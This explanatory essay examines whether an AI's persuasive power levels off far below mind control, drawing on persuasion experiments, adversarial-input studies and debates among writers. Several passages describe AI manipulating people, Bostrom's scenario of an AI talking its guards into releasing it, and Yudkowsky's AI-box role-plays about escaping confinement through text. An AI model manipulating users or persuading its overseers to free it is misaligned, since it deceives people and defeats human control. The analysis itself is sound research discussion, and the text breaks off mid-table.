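# Whether persuasive ability has a ceiling far below mind control

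## What persuasion, mind control and a ceiling mean

A persuasion ceiling is the level beyond which a more intelligent persuader would not change a listener noticeably more, given the same channel, time and resources. If a system far more intelligent than any human could only send you text messages and read your replies, what could it get you to believe or do? Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect its power over you to keep growing with its intelligence, others expect that power to level off far short of control, and a third group holds that even a modest edge over human persuaders would matter.

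In October 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, 2023). On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, posted that "so many people are going to get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", adding that he might be one of them. The term comes from gaming, where to "one-shot" an opponent is to defeat them with a single attack. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026), Musk named no system with this power and gave no evidence that one exists.

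Superhuman persuasion means persuasion clearly better than the best human persuaders achieve at the same task. An AI fundraiser that reliably collected more than the best human fundraisers would count. Musk's post makes a considerably stronger prediction, in which a single encounter overwhelms a person, and this is much closer to mind control.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the change. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not intended this.

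Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Writers disagree about whether it counts as persuasion. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat it as one of two kinds of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. They note that other scholars define persuasion more broadly, to include force and threats, or more narrowly, as rational argument alone. They also acknowledge that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice, because a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

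Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses one influential account that treats it as hidden influence. This account fits framing tricks, such as a surgeon mentioning a 90% survival rate but not the 10% fatality rate. It doesn't fit nagging and guilt trips well, because the victim almost always notices them.

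Experimenters who measure persuasion mostly record how far people moved, and the total can include both honest and dishonest persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against debating champions and professional canvassers. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of attitude change, and listeners appeared largely unable to tell them apart. A high score in such a contest therefore doesn't show that the persuader argued honestly.

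Coercion works by threat. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they refuse, whereas an offer proposes to make them better off if they agree. *Coercive Wage Offers* reports that twentieth-century scholars tended to hold that only threats can coerce, though some philosophers have since defended the idea of a coercive offer. Blackmail is coercion on the threat-based account. Paying a guard to leave a door unlocked is bribery, and paying a courier to deliver a parcel is trade. All of these can be done through text, just as arguing can, but the money or the damaging secret is what moves the person. If the target learns that the money or the secret does not exist, the message stops working. The line between persuasion and these other methods is not perfectly clear, however. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on work by Hovland and colleagues from 1953, list a speaker's ability to offer incentives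 such as money among the things that make persuasion effective.

Part of the argument over "superpersuasion", the usual term in online debate for persuasion far beyond the human level, is about what counts as persuasion. One participant in a forum discussion said they had believed for a year and a half that the idea made no sense unless it meant hypnosis and drugs, because they had pictured only ordinary talk that somehow produced agreement. They dropped the objection after a friend explained that blackmail, bribery and deception counted too. If one person thinks a superintelligent system could get past a guard by paying off his debts, and another thinks no speech could make him open the door, they don't yet disagree, because one is talking about bribery and the other about speech.

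Some disagreement remains after this clarification. Another participant in the same discussion replied that they did mean ordinary talk, since the best salespeople, politicians and cult leaders already win that sort of agreement from some people some of the time. This participant also complained that sceptics often attack a stronger claim than believers make, namely that a machine could persuade anyone of anything. It helps to state the scope explicitly. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) considers only the direct communication of information and opinions, and excludes cases such as an AI that runs a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

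### From a weak salesman to mind control

Mind control is the power to make a chosen person do or believe almost anything the controller picks, whatever that person wanted before. A swindler who writes to a million strangers and empties fifty bank accounts has only found fifty people on whom one story works. A mind controller could have chosen the fifty beforehand and made them do something else entirely.

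The idea of mind control dates from the early Cold War, when writers tried to explain how totalitarian governments seemed to indoctrinate prisoners of war through propaganda and torture, methods that go well beyond talk. Philosophers who write about free will discuss a related idea, the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation. They usually imagine it being done through supernatural intervention, direct engineering of the brain or a radical programme of indoctrination. The encyclopedia also says that the public almost certainly has a wildly exaggerated idea of the power of hypnosis and subliminal advertising.

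A writer on a discussion forum has sorted the powers between a feeble chatbot and this extreme into five levels.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuades you of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman | It convinces you of a well-supported idea that it is explaining, but could not talk you into a romantic trip |
| 2. Ordinary human | Does about as well as someone in your life who really wants something | It sells you a car as well as the best salesman at the local dealership |
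| 3. Charismatic leader | Matches the most persuasive people in history and gives you goals you would not otherwise have had | You devote your life to its cause |
| 4. Hypnotic | Achieves far more than the most persuasive humans, within limits | It finds the appeal that works best on each of a great many people and steers them all towards one goal |
| 5. Arbitrary behavioural control | Makes you do anything your body is capable of | It makes a noise, and you pick up an axe and start swinging it |

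The author splits the fourth level in two. The lower half is the case in the table, a charismatic leader's persuasion tailored to each listener and repeated across a large population. The upper half would get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible. The author would be surprised if anything above the lower half were possible, and very surprised by level five. This is one person's guess, from a post written in a day, and it rests on argument and analogy, not measurement. The ladder also combines two quantities, the number of listeners and the strength of the persuasion each one faces. Between level three and the lower half of level four, it is mainly the number of listeners that grows, and no listener need face persuasion much stronger than a charismatic leader's.

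A ceiling could lie at any of these heights, including above the best human and still far below mind control. Hackenburg and colleagues studied people who began a conversation opposed to a policy. Of those who talked with an AI, 48% ended up supporting the policy, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the various groups of human persuaders. About half of the opponents who talked with an AI still did not support the policy, even though these were ordinary questions of British policy, on which changing one's mind has few personal consequences. The result does not show where a ceiling lies, because a later system may do better, but someone can accept it and still doubt that any system will reach the upper levels.

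### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

In the attitude experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant first rated a policy stance on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A computer then randomly assigned the participant to a persuader or to a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards the participant rated the stance again. The persuasive effect is the difference in percentage points between the two groups' average final ratings, statistically adjusted for their starting ratings. The control group lets the researchers separate the persuader's effect from any change caused by taking part in a study and answering the same questions twice.

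The same average effect can come from very different changes in individual people. Suppose ten people talk to a persuader, ten have the neutral chat, and everyone starts at 30, mildly opposed. The control group stays at 30. In the persuaded group, eight people stay at 30 and two jump to 80, so the group's average rises to (8 × 30 + 2 × 80) / 10 = 40 and the persuasive effect is 10 points. A second persuader moves all ten people from 30 to 40. The effect is again 10 points, but nobody crosses the midpoint. The share of opponents who change sides distinguishes these two cases, which makes it more informative about mind control than the average alone.

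The meaning of a percentage point also depends on the outcome measured. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the signing of a real petition by over 10 points compared with a neutral chat, or more than ten extra signers per hundred people. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants give away part of a £1 bonus, one point meant an extra penny given per person on average. A ten-point shift on an attitude scale means neither of these things, nor does it mean that one person in ten changed sides.

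The upper limit of the scale can look like a persuasion ceiling. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement (the 25th percentile) and by 3.7 points among people with fairly high agreement (the 75th). They suggest that the second group may have had less room to move. If researchers tested increasingly skilled persuaders on people who already mostly agreed, the results would level off whether or not persuasion itself had a ceiling.

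### One conversation, many months, a whole society

A claim that persuasion has a ceiling may be about a single conversation, influence that builds up over months, or influence over a whole society. The experiments above mostly concern single conversations, and a limit there does not determine the limits for the other two.

The effect of a single conversation fades over months as people forget or reconsider. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. But a system that talks with the same person every week can renew its effect before it fades. In the simplest model, each conversation adds *a* points and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until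 the next one, so the total approaches *a* / (1 − *r*). With 5 points per conversation, the shift settles at 10 points if half survives each time and at 25 points if four fifths survive. The model assumes that every conversation works equally well, but listeners might grow bored or wary, or come to trust the system more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that over prolonged contact, a system could also persuade in steps too small for the person to notice.

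Influence over a society depends first on how many people pay attention to a persuader, how often and for how long. If a conversation moves its participants by 10 points and one adult in fifty takes part, the average across all adults moves by 0.2 points. Rival persuaders may cancel this shift, or the people who changed their minds may increase it by passing on their new opinion. Burtell and Woodside describe a less direct route, in which automated accounts make an idea look more popular than it is and people conform to what seems to be the common view. A society-wide shift of a fraction of a point would be invisible on most questions, but it could decide one on which opinion was almost evenly divided.

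## The view that persuasion keeps growing with intelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that he calls cognitive superpowers. One is "social manipulation", the skill of modelling people's psychology, manipulating them and persuading them through rhetoric. An AI that excelled at this could recruit human supporters, talk its guards into releasing it and persuade governments to adopt a course of action. In a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, the essayist Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of the book, describes the six abilities as what an AI would have to master to take over the world. Bostrom also argues that a system good enough at raising its own intelligence could use that ability to gain the other five. On this view, becoming smarter makes a system more persuasive, just as it makes it better at hacking or inventing technology.

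Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made a stronger claim in 2002. In a short dialogue, one speaker suggests keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other replies that humans are not secure, and that a mind faster and better than ours "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". In computing, a system is insecure if some input would make it do what its owner forbids, even if nobody has found that input yet. Yudkowsky thinks of people in the same way. He later wrote that if you can't imagine any message that would change your mind, your brain has searched for one and failed to find it, which doesn't show that none exists.

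### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky tried to back up this claim by playing the AI himself. In the AI-box experiment, one person plays a confined AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They type to each other in private for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including flat refusal, but has to keep talking. The AI player may deceive the gatekeeper but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, which rules out bribery and blackmail. A release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it voluntarily. Yudkowsky promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 for holding out in the first game and $20 in the second.

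In March and July 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky played the role of an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, and both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games with people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one, lost two and then stopped.

Nobody outside the games knows why three gatekeepers gave way, because the rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that readers could not decide they would have resisted the particular argument used, but it also prevents anyone from checking what happened, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers knew that no real AI would escape. The rules also helped the AI player, who decided what any test of the imaginary AI would show, while the gatekeeper could not consult a real friend. One reader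 of Yudkowsky's account pointed out that a person who could make anyone do anything through text would never have trouble finding donors for his institute. The games suggest that a determined human can sometimes persuade someone who felt certain of resisting, but this falls far short of mind control.

The case for the view depends much more on four arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
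|---|---|---|
| Human variation | People differ greatly in persuasive power. Nothing suggests that the best of them has reached the limit. | A more intelligent persuader would probably surpass them all. |
| Search | A persuader with a good model of a listener can try many messages on the model and send the best. More intelligence gives a better model and a wider search. | A more intelligent persuader would find messages that work better on that listener. |
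| Honest offers | People tend to do what they can see is in their interest. A more intelligent persuader would find more actions that serve both the listener and itself. | It could out-persuade any human without deceiving anyone. |
| Crafted inputs | Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can make an artificial neural network give a wrong answer. Brains are networks too, and may have similar weaknesses. | A capable enough system might find inputs that move people in ways ordinary argument cannot. |

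### Is the best human the limit?

The blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that one could become a "super-Hubbard", able to attract even people who would normally never join a cult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that anyone who thinks an ability stops at the most extreme case observed so far should have to prove it. Socrates, he wrote, might have guessed that the temperature can't fall below about 40°F, since Athens probably never got much colder. People found the real minimum, absolute zero, only through careful experiment and theory. Alexander accepted that the best manipulator we know of might also be the best possible one, but he had seen no evidence for it.

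This is a good reply to anyone who treats the human record as a limit, but it doesn't show where the limit is. The limit on persuasion could be just above Hubbard's ability, even though absolute zero is about 500 degrees Fahrenheit below Socrates' guess.

One participant in a forum discussion argued that a system could become superhumanly persuasive by imitating existing human persuaders. Each very effective salesman, politician or cult leader fails with most people, but most people are susceptible to somebody, so a system that could imitate all of these persuaders would succeed with most people. Suppose ten persuaders each win over one person in ten. If susceptibility to each is independent, a system that imitated the right persuader for each listener would win over 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65% of people. If the same tenth of people falls for all ten persuaders, the system wins over only 10%.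 The argument depends on how far the groups overlap and on whether a machine can play these parts. Words that work for a large, intimidating man may fail for a child, or for something the listener knows is an AI.

Differences in persuasive ability between people support the view only if intelligence explains much of them. Hubbard's advantage might have come from confidence or shamelessness, and a more intelligent system wouldn't necessarily have more of either. A defender of the view replied to a sceptic that success in almost every field is strongly correlated with general intelligence, even among the most successful. The sceptic answered that the correlation is weaker and differs between fields, and that extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns where outcomes are hard to predict. Neither gave figures for persuasion itself.

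The best humans may also be closer to the limit in persuasion than in, say, mathematics. Persuading others has long helped humans survive and reproduce, so evolution may have honed the skill. The forum writer who raised this point predicted that superhuman mathematics would therefore arrive long before superhuman persuasion. The argument is mainly about which comes first, though, and it would imply a ceiling only if evolution had already found nearly everything that works.

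The claim that AI can persuade better than the best humans used to rest on analogy, but there is now direct evidence for it in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues concluded from their contests that AI was a more capable conversational persuader than the most expert humans they could recruit, and that training the humans did not appear to close the gap (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*). However, those experts were debating champions and canvassers rather than cult leaders, and the contests tested opinions on policy, which are easier to change than a way of life.

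### Great leaders and their luck

Alexander also denied that Hubbard marks the top of the human range. He suggested that we stop calling people cult leaders once they succeed well enough. He put Adolf Hitler a level above Hubbard. Hitler joined a party of 55 members and became dictator of one of the world's great powers in about ten years, by Alexander's count. Above Hitler he put Muhammad, whom he called a genius at creating movements, though he did not mean that Muhammad was evil or manipulative. Muhammad was a merchant who began by converting his family and then his friends. His own city expelled him, he converted another, and he returned at the head of an army. He ruled Arabia by the time he died at 62, and Alexander estimated that about a fifth of the world's people still try to follow his example. Alexander concluded that we should worry about the level above Muhammad.

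Persuasion explains only part of these careers. Hitler's party never won more than about 37% of the vote in a free national election, and once in power he jailed and killed his opponents. Alexander cites an estimate that 90% of Germans approved of Hitler even during the war, but people under a dictatorship have good reason to hide their disapproval. Muhammad's followers conquered much of the territory in which Islam later took hold, and religions grow largely because parents pass their faith to their children. If persuasion excludes force, the strongest evidence comes from the early years, when each man had few followers and little to offer them except words.

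A sceptic on a discussion forum went further and doubted that history offers any clear case of extraordinary political talent. The sceptic argued that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, never repeatedly in very different political environments, and that the charismatic ones probably succeeded because they were the right person in the right place at the right time. The sceptic saw the same pattern in sales, where, past a fairly low level of skill, finding the right customers and making many attempts matter most.

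Another writer replied that seizing an opportunity is itself a skill. Lenin failed for years, but he was ready when the First World War gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait through years of failure. A political movement can also help to destabilise a society, so a clever leader depends less on luck than a dull one. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Such open, deliberate ambition is rare in the population but common among dictators, which suggests to the writer that dictators got what they were aiming for. The writer concedes that Napoleon seems more of an opportunist.

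The reply shows that luck was probably not the whole story, but it can't show how much skill mattered, because historians mostly remember the winners. If ten thousand people sought absolute power and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining it by luck, about ten would succeed, and all ten would probably have been ambitious planners. To separate skill from luck, we would need to know how many equally ambitious planners failed, or to see one person succeed repeatedly in different settings.

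The defender of the view also suggests that an AI could support many would-be leaders at once and put more effort into those who make progress. This might well work because the AI would be making more attempts, but it doesn't show that the AI could change any one listener's mind better than a human could.

### Searching for the right message

A human persuader usually gets one attempt at a conversation, but a system with a good enough model of the listener could simulate the conversation thousands of times before choosing what to say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #92* that it is absurd to think humans are near the limit of persuasion. He starts with an imitation of the best human persuaders, then adds the ability to read every signal the listener gives, unlimited time to think, vast knowledge and freedom from emotional mistakes. He also adds Monte Carlo tree search against simulated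 humans, which plays out many possible continuations of a conversation and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. He accepts that it is reasonable to ask how early in the development of AI such an ability would appear.

How much the search gains depends on the quality of the model. Suppose the effects of the possible messages on one listener follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* points, and suppose the model's predictions have a correlation of *r* with the true effects. If the persuader tries *n* messages on the model and sends the one with the highest predicted effect, its average gain over a message picked at random is

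gain = *r* × *s* × *m*(*n*),

where *m*(*n*) is the average height of the largest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. This is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 4.9 for a million. With *s* = 2 and *r* = 0.5, the persuader gains 1.5 points by trying 10 messages, 2.5 by trying 100 and 4.9 by trying a million. The last step takes ten thousand times as much searching and doesn't quite double the gain. A perfect model would double the gain at every size of search.

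This simple calculation suggests that more computing power alone would soon bring little extra persuasion. It could understate the gain in at least two ways. If a few rare messages work far better than a bell curve would predict, a wide search would gain much more. A persuader in a conversation can also choose a new message at every turn. If the persuader gained 2.5 points at each of ten turns and every gain lasted, the total would be 25 points. The gains may not add up, because later turns may only repeat what earlier ones achieved, and because errors in the model grow as the simulated conversation gets further from the real one.

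A better model requires information about the listener. *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion* includes the prediction that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion because it can discover each person's secrets, fears and desires and work out what would make them give in. Another forum participant imagines a politician who could talk to every voter alone for fifteen minutes and keep bringing up, unprompted, the things that voter already believes are true and important. No human candidate has time for this, but an AI could have such a conversation with everyone willing to talk to it.

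One critic doubts that developers can build the necessary model, because they cannot measure at scale how persuasive a given reply was and so have nothing to train on. This objection seems too strong for small changes of opinion, since an experimenter can ask people for their views before and after a conversation. It is more convincing for large and lasting changes. A system learning what makes someone abandon a career or a religion might have to wait years for each result, and few people would supply one.

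*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, points out that whole industries, including advertising and political campaigning, have long worked on refining persuasion. It raises the possibility that language models add little, either because they can't improve on the best messages people already write or because messages on opposite sides cancel out. The later contests with expert humans count against the first reason, at least for live conversation, but don't test the second.

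### Persuasion without deceit

One forum essay argues that a superhuman persuader could succeed through honesty alone, without the manipulation most people imagine. According to the essay, the easiest way to get someone to act is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is. A more intelligent system would find more such actions that also served its own ends. Its success with honest methods would set a lower bound on its persuasive power, because a system willing to deceive could use those methods as well as deceptive ones.

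The essay compares a powerful persuader with a market maker, a dealer who buys and sells shares on demand. Sellers don't have to wait for a buyer, and the dealer profits from the difference between its buying and selling prices. The essay's main example is Lyndon Johnson, whose rise in the United States Senate Robert Caro describes in *Master of the Senate*. When Johnson became Democratic leader, the post had almost no formal authority, and both of the previous leaders had lost their seats. Senators got committee places largely by seniority, and many had places they didn't particularly want. Johnson treated all 203 places as tradable and persuaded senators to exchange theirs for ones they valued more. They knew that Johnson had helped them and might not do so again if they displeased him. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. The essay argues that an AI could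 do the same for far more people, and that each success would bring it more clients and more knowledge of what they wanted.

Part of this is trade, not persuasion in the sense used here. Johnson was persuading when he told a senator about an advantage the senator had overlooked, but he was trading when he supplied the advantage himself. The argument strongly suggests that a more intelligent system could get people to do more things. How much of that would be persuasion depends on how much people could gain just from learning what is already true.

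Readers of the essay objected that lies often work better than honest information. Public health officials have spent years truthfully telling people that exercise and better food would benefit them, while fad diets spread without any such campaign. The author replied that people may reasonably prefer comfort today to a benefit thirty years away, so the campaigns recommend a trade-off they don't want. This explains the failure, but it defines "interest" so broadly that the word covers whatever people act on. It also makes the lower bound less impressive, because the honest persuader can then only point out actions that suit the listener's present preferences.

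People can also refuse a sound argument because of who is making it. Cegłowski describes people in robes and beads who live in a remote compound and whose arguments nobody can refute. You would still conclude from experience that they are a cult, and you may be right to walk away. Even a persuader with true evidence needs the listener's trust. The essay's author agrees that bare assertion convinces few people and that lying damages credibility when the two parties will meet again. A system known to deceive would therefore be less persuasive even when honest, so honest persuasion sets a firm lower bound on persuasive ability only for a system that people still trust.

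However high this bound is, it falls short of mind control, because the market maker can bring about only what each person is willing to accept. The essay describes a different danger, in which each deal benefits the person who accepts it but the deals together give the AI more power than anyone wanted it to have. Competing AIs might make better offers and limit what any one of them could take, though the author doubts that they would stay evenly matched.

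### Inputs crafted against the brain

If some inputs could bypass a person's judgment altogether, a persuader would need neither a good reason nor a good offer. The idea comes from research on artificial neural networks. A researcher can alter a picture of an elephant so slightly that a person sees no important change, but a network that had classified it correctly will now label it a clock with high confidence. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Two groups have looked for something similar in people.

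Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an artificial adversary to steer people's choices in three simple computer tasks. They fitted a neural network to records of people's behaviour in each task, trained the adversary against that network, and then tested it on real people. The method is a small working example of search against a model of the listener, although the adversary sent no arguments.

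In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, each of which sometimes paid a reward. The adversary decided when rewards would be available but had to assign the same number to both options. It led people to choose its preferred option about 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. In another task, people had to press a key for one symbol but not for another, and the adversary raised errors by almost 25% by choosing the order of the symbols. The third was an investment game in which the adversary decided how much of each investment to pay back. One version learned to keep as much money as it could and another to even out the two players' earnings, and both did well.

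Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether changes designed to fool artificial neural networks also affect human judgment. They made two slightly altered versions of a picture, one of which pushed a network towards answering "cat". Participants saw the two versions side by side and chose which looked more like a cat, although neither resembled one. Participants picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

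Both experiments show that an artificial system can find ways to influence people that they would struggle to notice or explain, but the effects are small and narrow. People in the image study had no reason to prefer either answer, so even a faint influence could sway their choice. People in the reward task were trying to learn which option paid better, and the adversary controlled all the evidence they had. Even so, they chose the option it was steering them away from about 30% of the time. A persuader who can only send messages has far less control over what a listener sees, and the listener usually cares about the answer.

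Attacking a brain is also harder than attacking an artificial network. An attacker can copy the network, test millions of inputs on the copy and rely on the original staying the same. Nobody can copy a person, and people learn from experience and warn one another. One sceptic argues that a hacker can take control of a computer suddenly, whereas people start to resist once they notice something strange happening in their society. Those who take the crafted-input argument seriously sometimes cite users who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, but these cases may not involve the kind of hidden weakness that adversarial examples exploit. A closer parallel would be a short text that reliably made people do something they cared about not doing, which neither experiment tested.

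## The view that persuasion levels off far below control

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that any short text could make people do something they deeply want not to do. In a 2023 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said that even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct "10 words that will make me kill myself". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed, though he worries about AI far more than Caplan does.

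Caplan's claim is about what words do to a listener, not about a shortage of possible messages. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings, and even if nearly all of them are nonsense, nobody could ever test the rest. The ten words "Your son was in a crash. Come to the hospital." would make most parents drop whatever they were doing, even if the message were a lie, because they already want to help their son. A message can exploit a goal the listener already has, but a mind controller would also need messages that override or replace such goals.

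Ten words is an easy case for the sceptic, but Caplan thinks that more words can have a large effect. He once asked his Twitter followers how many children his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* had persuaded them to have, and the answers added up to hundreds. Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant, put the chance that the book had tipped his decision at 10% or 20%, since he had been close to deciding anyway. Caplan also thinks it is very hard for a normal person to follow a biased news source for a long time without absorbing its outlook, even if they know about the bias. A sceptic therefore still has to explain why long and skilful persuasion would level off.

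### Hawking's cat

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, Maciej Cegłowski argues that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, even if he had modelled the cat's behaviour and devoted his whole career to feline motivation. Cegłowski suggests that an AI on a server would be in a similar position, because it would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. If the gap in intelligence were large enough, the AI might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

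Cegłowski anticipates the objection that Hawking was disabled, so he adds the example of Einstein, whom he jokingly describes as burly. Einstein would have had to use force on his cat, and the cat would have put up a good fight. Cegłowski's last example is the Australian army's failure to wipe out emus with machine guns in the 1930s. Only Hawking's cat bears on persuasion, because the other two examples are about force.

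Unlike cats, people understand language. An AI that has learned from vast amounts of human writing also knows far more about people than Hawking could have known about cats. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to Cegłowski that some abilities are very general. Whatever makes humans better than mice at building submarines and particle accelerators evolved to solve different problems. An AI's general ability might likewise extend to understanding creatures unlike itself. But even a perfect understanding of the cat doesn't guarantee that Hawking could say anything to move it, and the same might be true of some people and some requests.

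Cegłowski also describes how Scott Alexander stopped trusting good arguments. When Alexander was young, he read several crank histories of the ancient world and found each of them convincing. Then he read the rebuttals and found those convincing too. Because the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that feeling convinced by a theory was very little evidence that it was true, an attitude he calls "epistemic learned helplessness". A more brilliant argument would do little to persuade such a listener, who already knows that false theories can sound brilliant. His attitude would probably protect him less well against a persuader who first became his friend.

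### Mercier on why people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives the fullest scientific defence of the sceptical view in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that if believing others had often harmed listeners, people would have evolved to ignore speech. Because people do rely on speech, he infers that they evolved ways of filtering it, which he calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and judge whether the speaker is well informed and means them well. If the claim fails these checks, they keep their old belief.

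Mercier predicts that exhaustion makes people more stubborn, because they no longer have the energy to follow the reasons that might have changed their minds. This contradicts the popular picture of brainwashing, in which exhaustion breaks down a person's defences and lets any message in.

Mercier has to explain why people still believe some very strange things, and he argues that they often do little about these beliefs. In 2016 a false story spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a ring of child abusers. Many people said they believed it, but most of them did no more than leave the restaurant an angry review. One man turned up with a rifle, but Mercier takes the inaction of the others as a sign that their belief was shallow. If he is right, a persuader could greatly change people's answers on a questionnaire without getting them to do much.

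This argument applies less well to AI because open vigilance evolved to deal with human speakers. When a person writes you a patient 600-word answer, the effort is some evidence that they care. A chatbot produces the same answer with almost no effort, and you may trust it anyway. The checks on accuracy also seem to have done little to expose false claims in the contests run by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Mercier's theory is a good reason to expect people to resist requests that would plainly hurt them, but a weaker reason to expect them to resist a pleasant, knowledgeable adviser whose motives they can't see.

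### A prediction about self-interest

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They expect this to hold especially when the humans work in teams and have simple software to help them. They argue that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance affects the outcome so much that even a perfect reasoner would often fail, and that humans already perform close to the limit.

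People who hold this view think the words about self-interest matter because listeners give up nothing in most tests of persuasion. In one evaluation of dangerous AI capabilities, some participants only reported whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity unprompted. Neither test shows whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

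Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have revised the prediction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay from September 2025, they stress that their general outlook applies to AI as a whole, not only to large language models. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the original essay, quotes the prediction unchanged and claims that events are already proving it wrong. The critique cites a study in which GPT-4 out-argued humans in most debates when it had personal information about its opponents. It also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and the case of a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion.

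None of this tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The deaths are grave, but some of these people may already have been in crisis, and nobody knows what effect a trained human manipulator would have had on them. The contests with expert humans come closer. Clark reports that the humans could match the AI systems only when the systems were artificially constrained, which makes it hard to argue that trained humans are near the limit of persuasion in general. But participants had at most a £1 bonus to lose, so the claim about self-interest is still open.

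It would also be hard to test, because "against their own self-interest" has two meanings. Someone who puts their savings into a fake investment acts against their interest without knowing it, and swindlers persuade people to do this every day. Handing over savings while knowing that nothing will come back is much stranger. An AI could become far better than humans at the first kind of persuasion and still fail at the second.

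The reasoning behind the prediction looks weaker than the prediction itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that human methods of predicting protein shapes got stuck at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Anyone who had taken the human plateau as the limit would have been badly wrong. The critique also cites an estimate that language models will match the best human forecasters by the middle of 2027. That wouldn't falsify the forecasting prediction, but it would bring the models to the limit it sets.

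A reader of AI Snake Oil, the two authors' newsletter, suggested a different basis for the prediction. People notice when someone is getting in the way of their goals, work out what is happening and change how they think, so the mind the persuader is trying to influence keeps changing. The reader compared this with the halting problem, the mathematical result that no single program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. But that comparison would rule out ordinary persuasion too, and people predict each other well enough to sell cars. A persuader doesn't need a method that works on every possible mind. The point about adaptation holds without the comparison, as long as the listener notices the persuader at work.

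### What a better message can't supply

Elsewhere in the interview, Caplan gives an economist's reason for doubting that intelligence alone can do very much. If an AI gave away perfect instructions for building a nuclear bomb, few people could use them, because they would still lack materials such as plutonium. Persuasion may also require several things besides a well-chosen message.

| What limits the persuader | Why a better message may not help | What the persuader could try |
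|---|---|---|
| Priors | A listener who is nearly certain can hear a good argument and still think the claim improbable | Offer evidence that the listener can check, or move in small steps |
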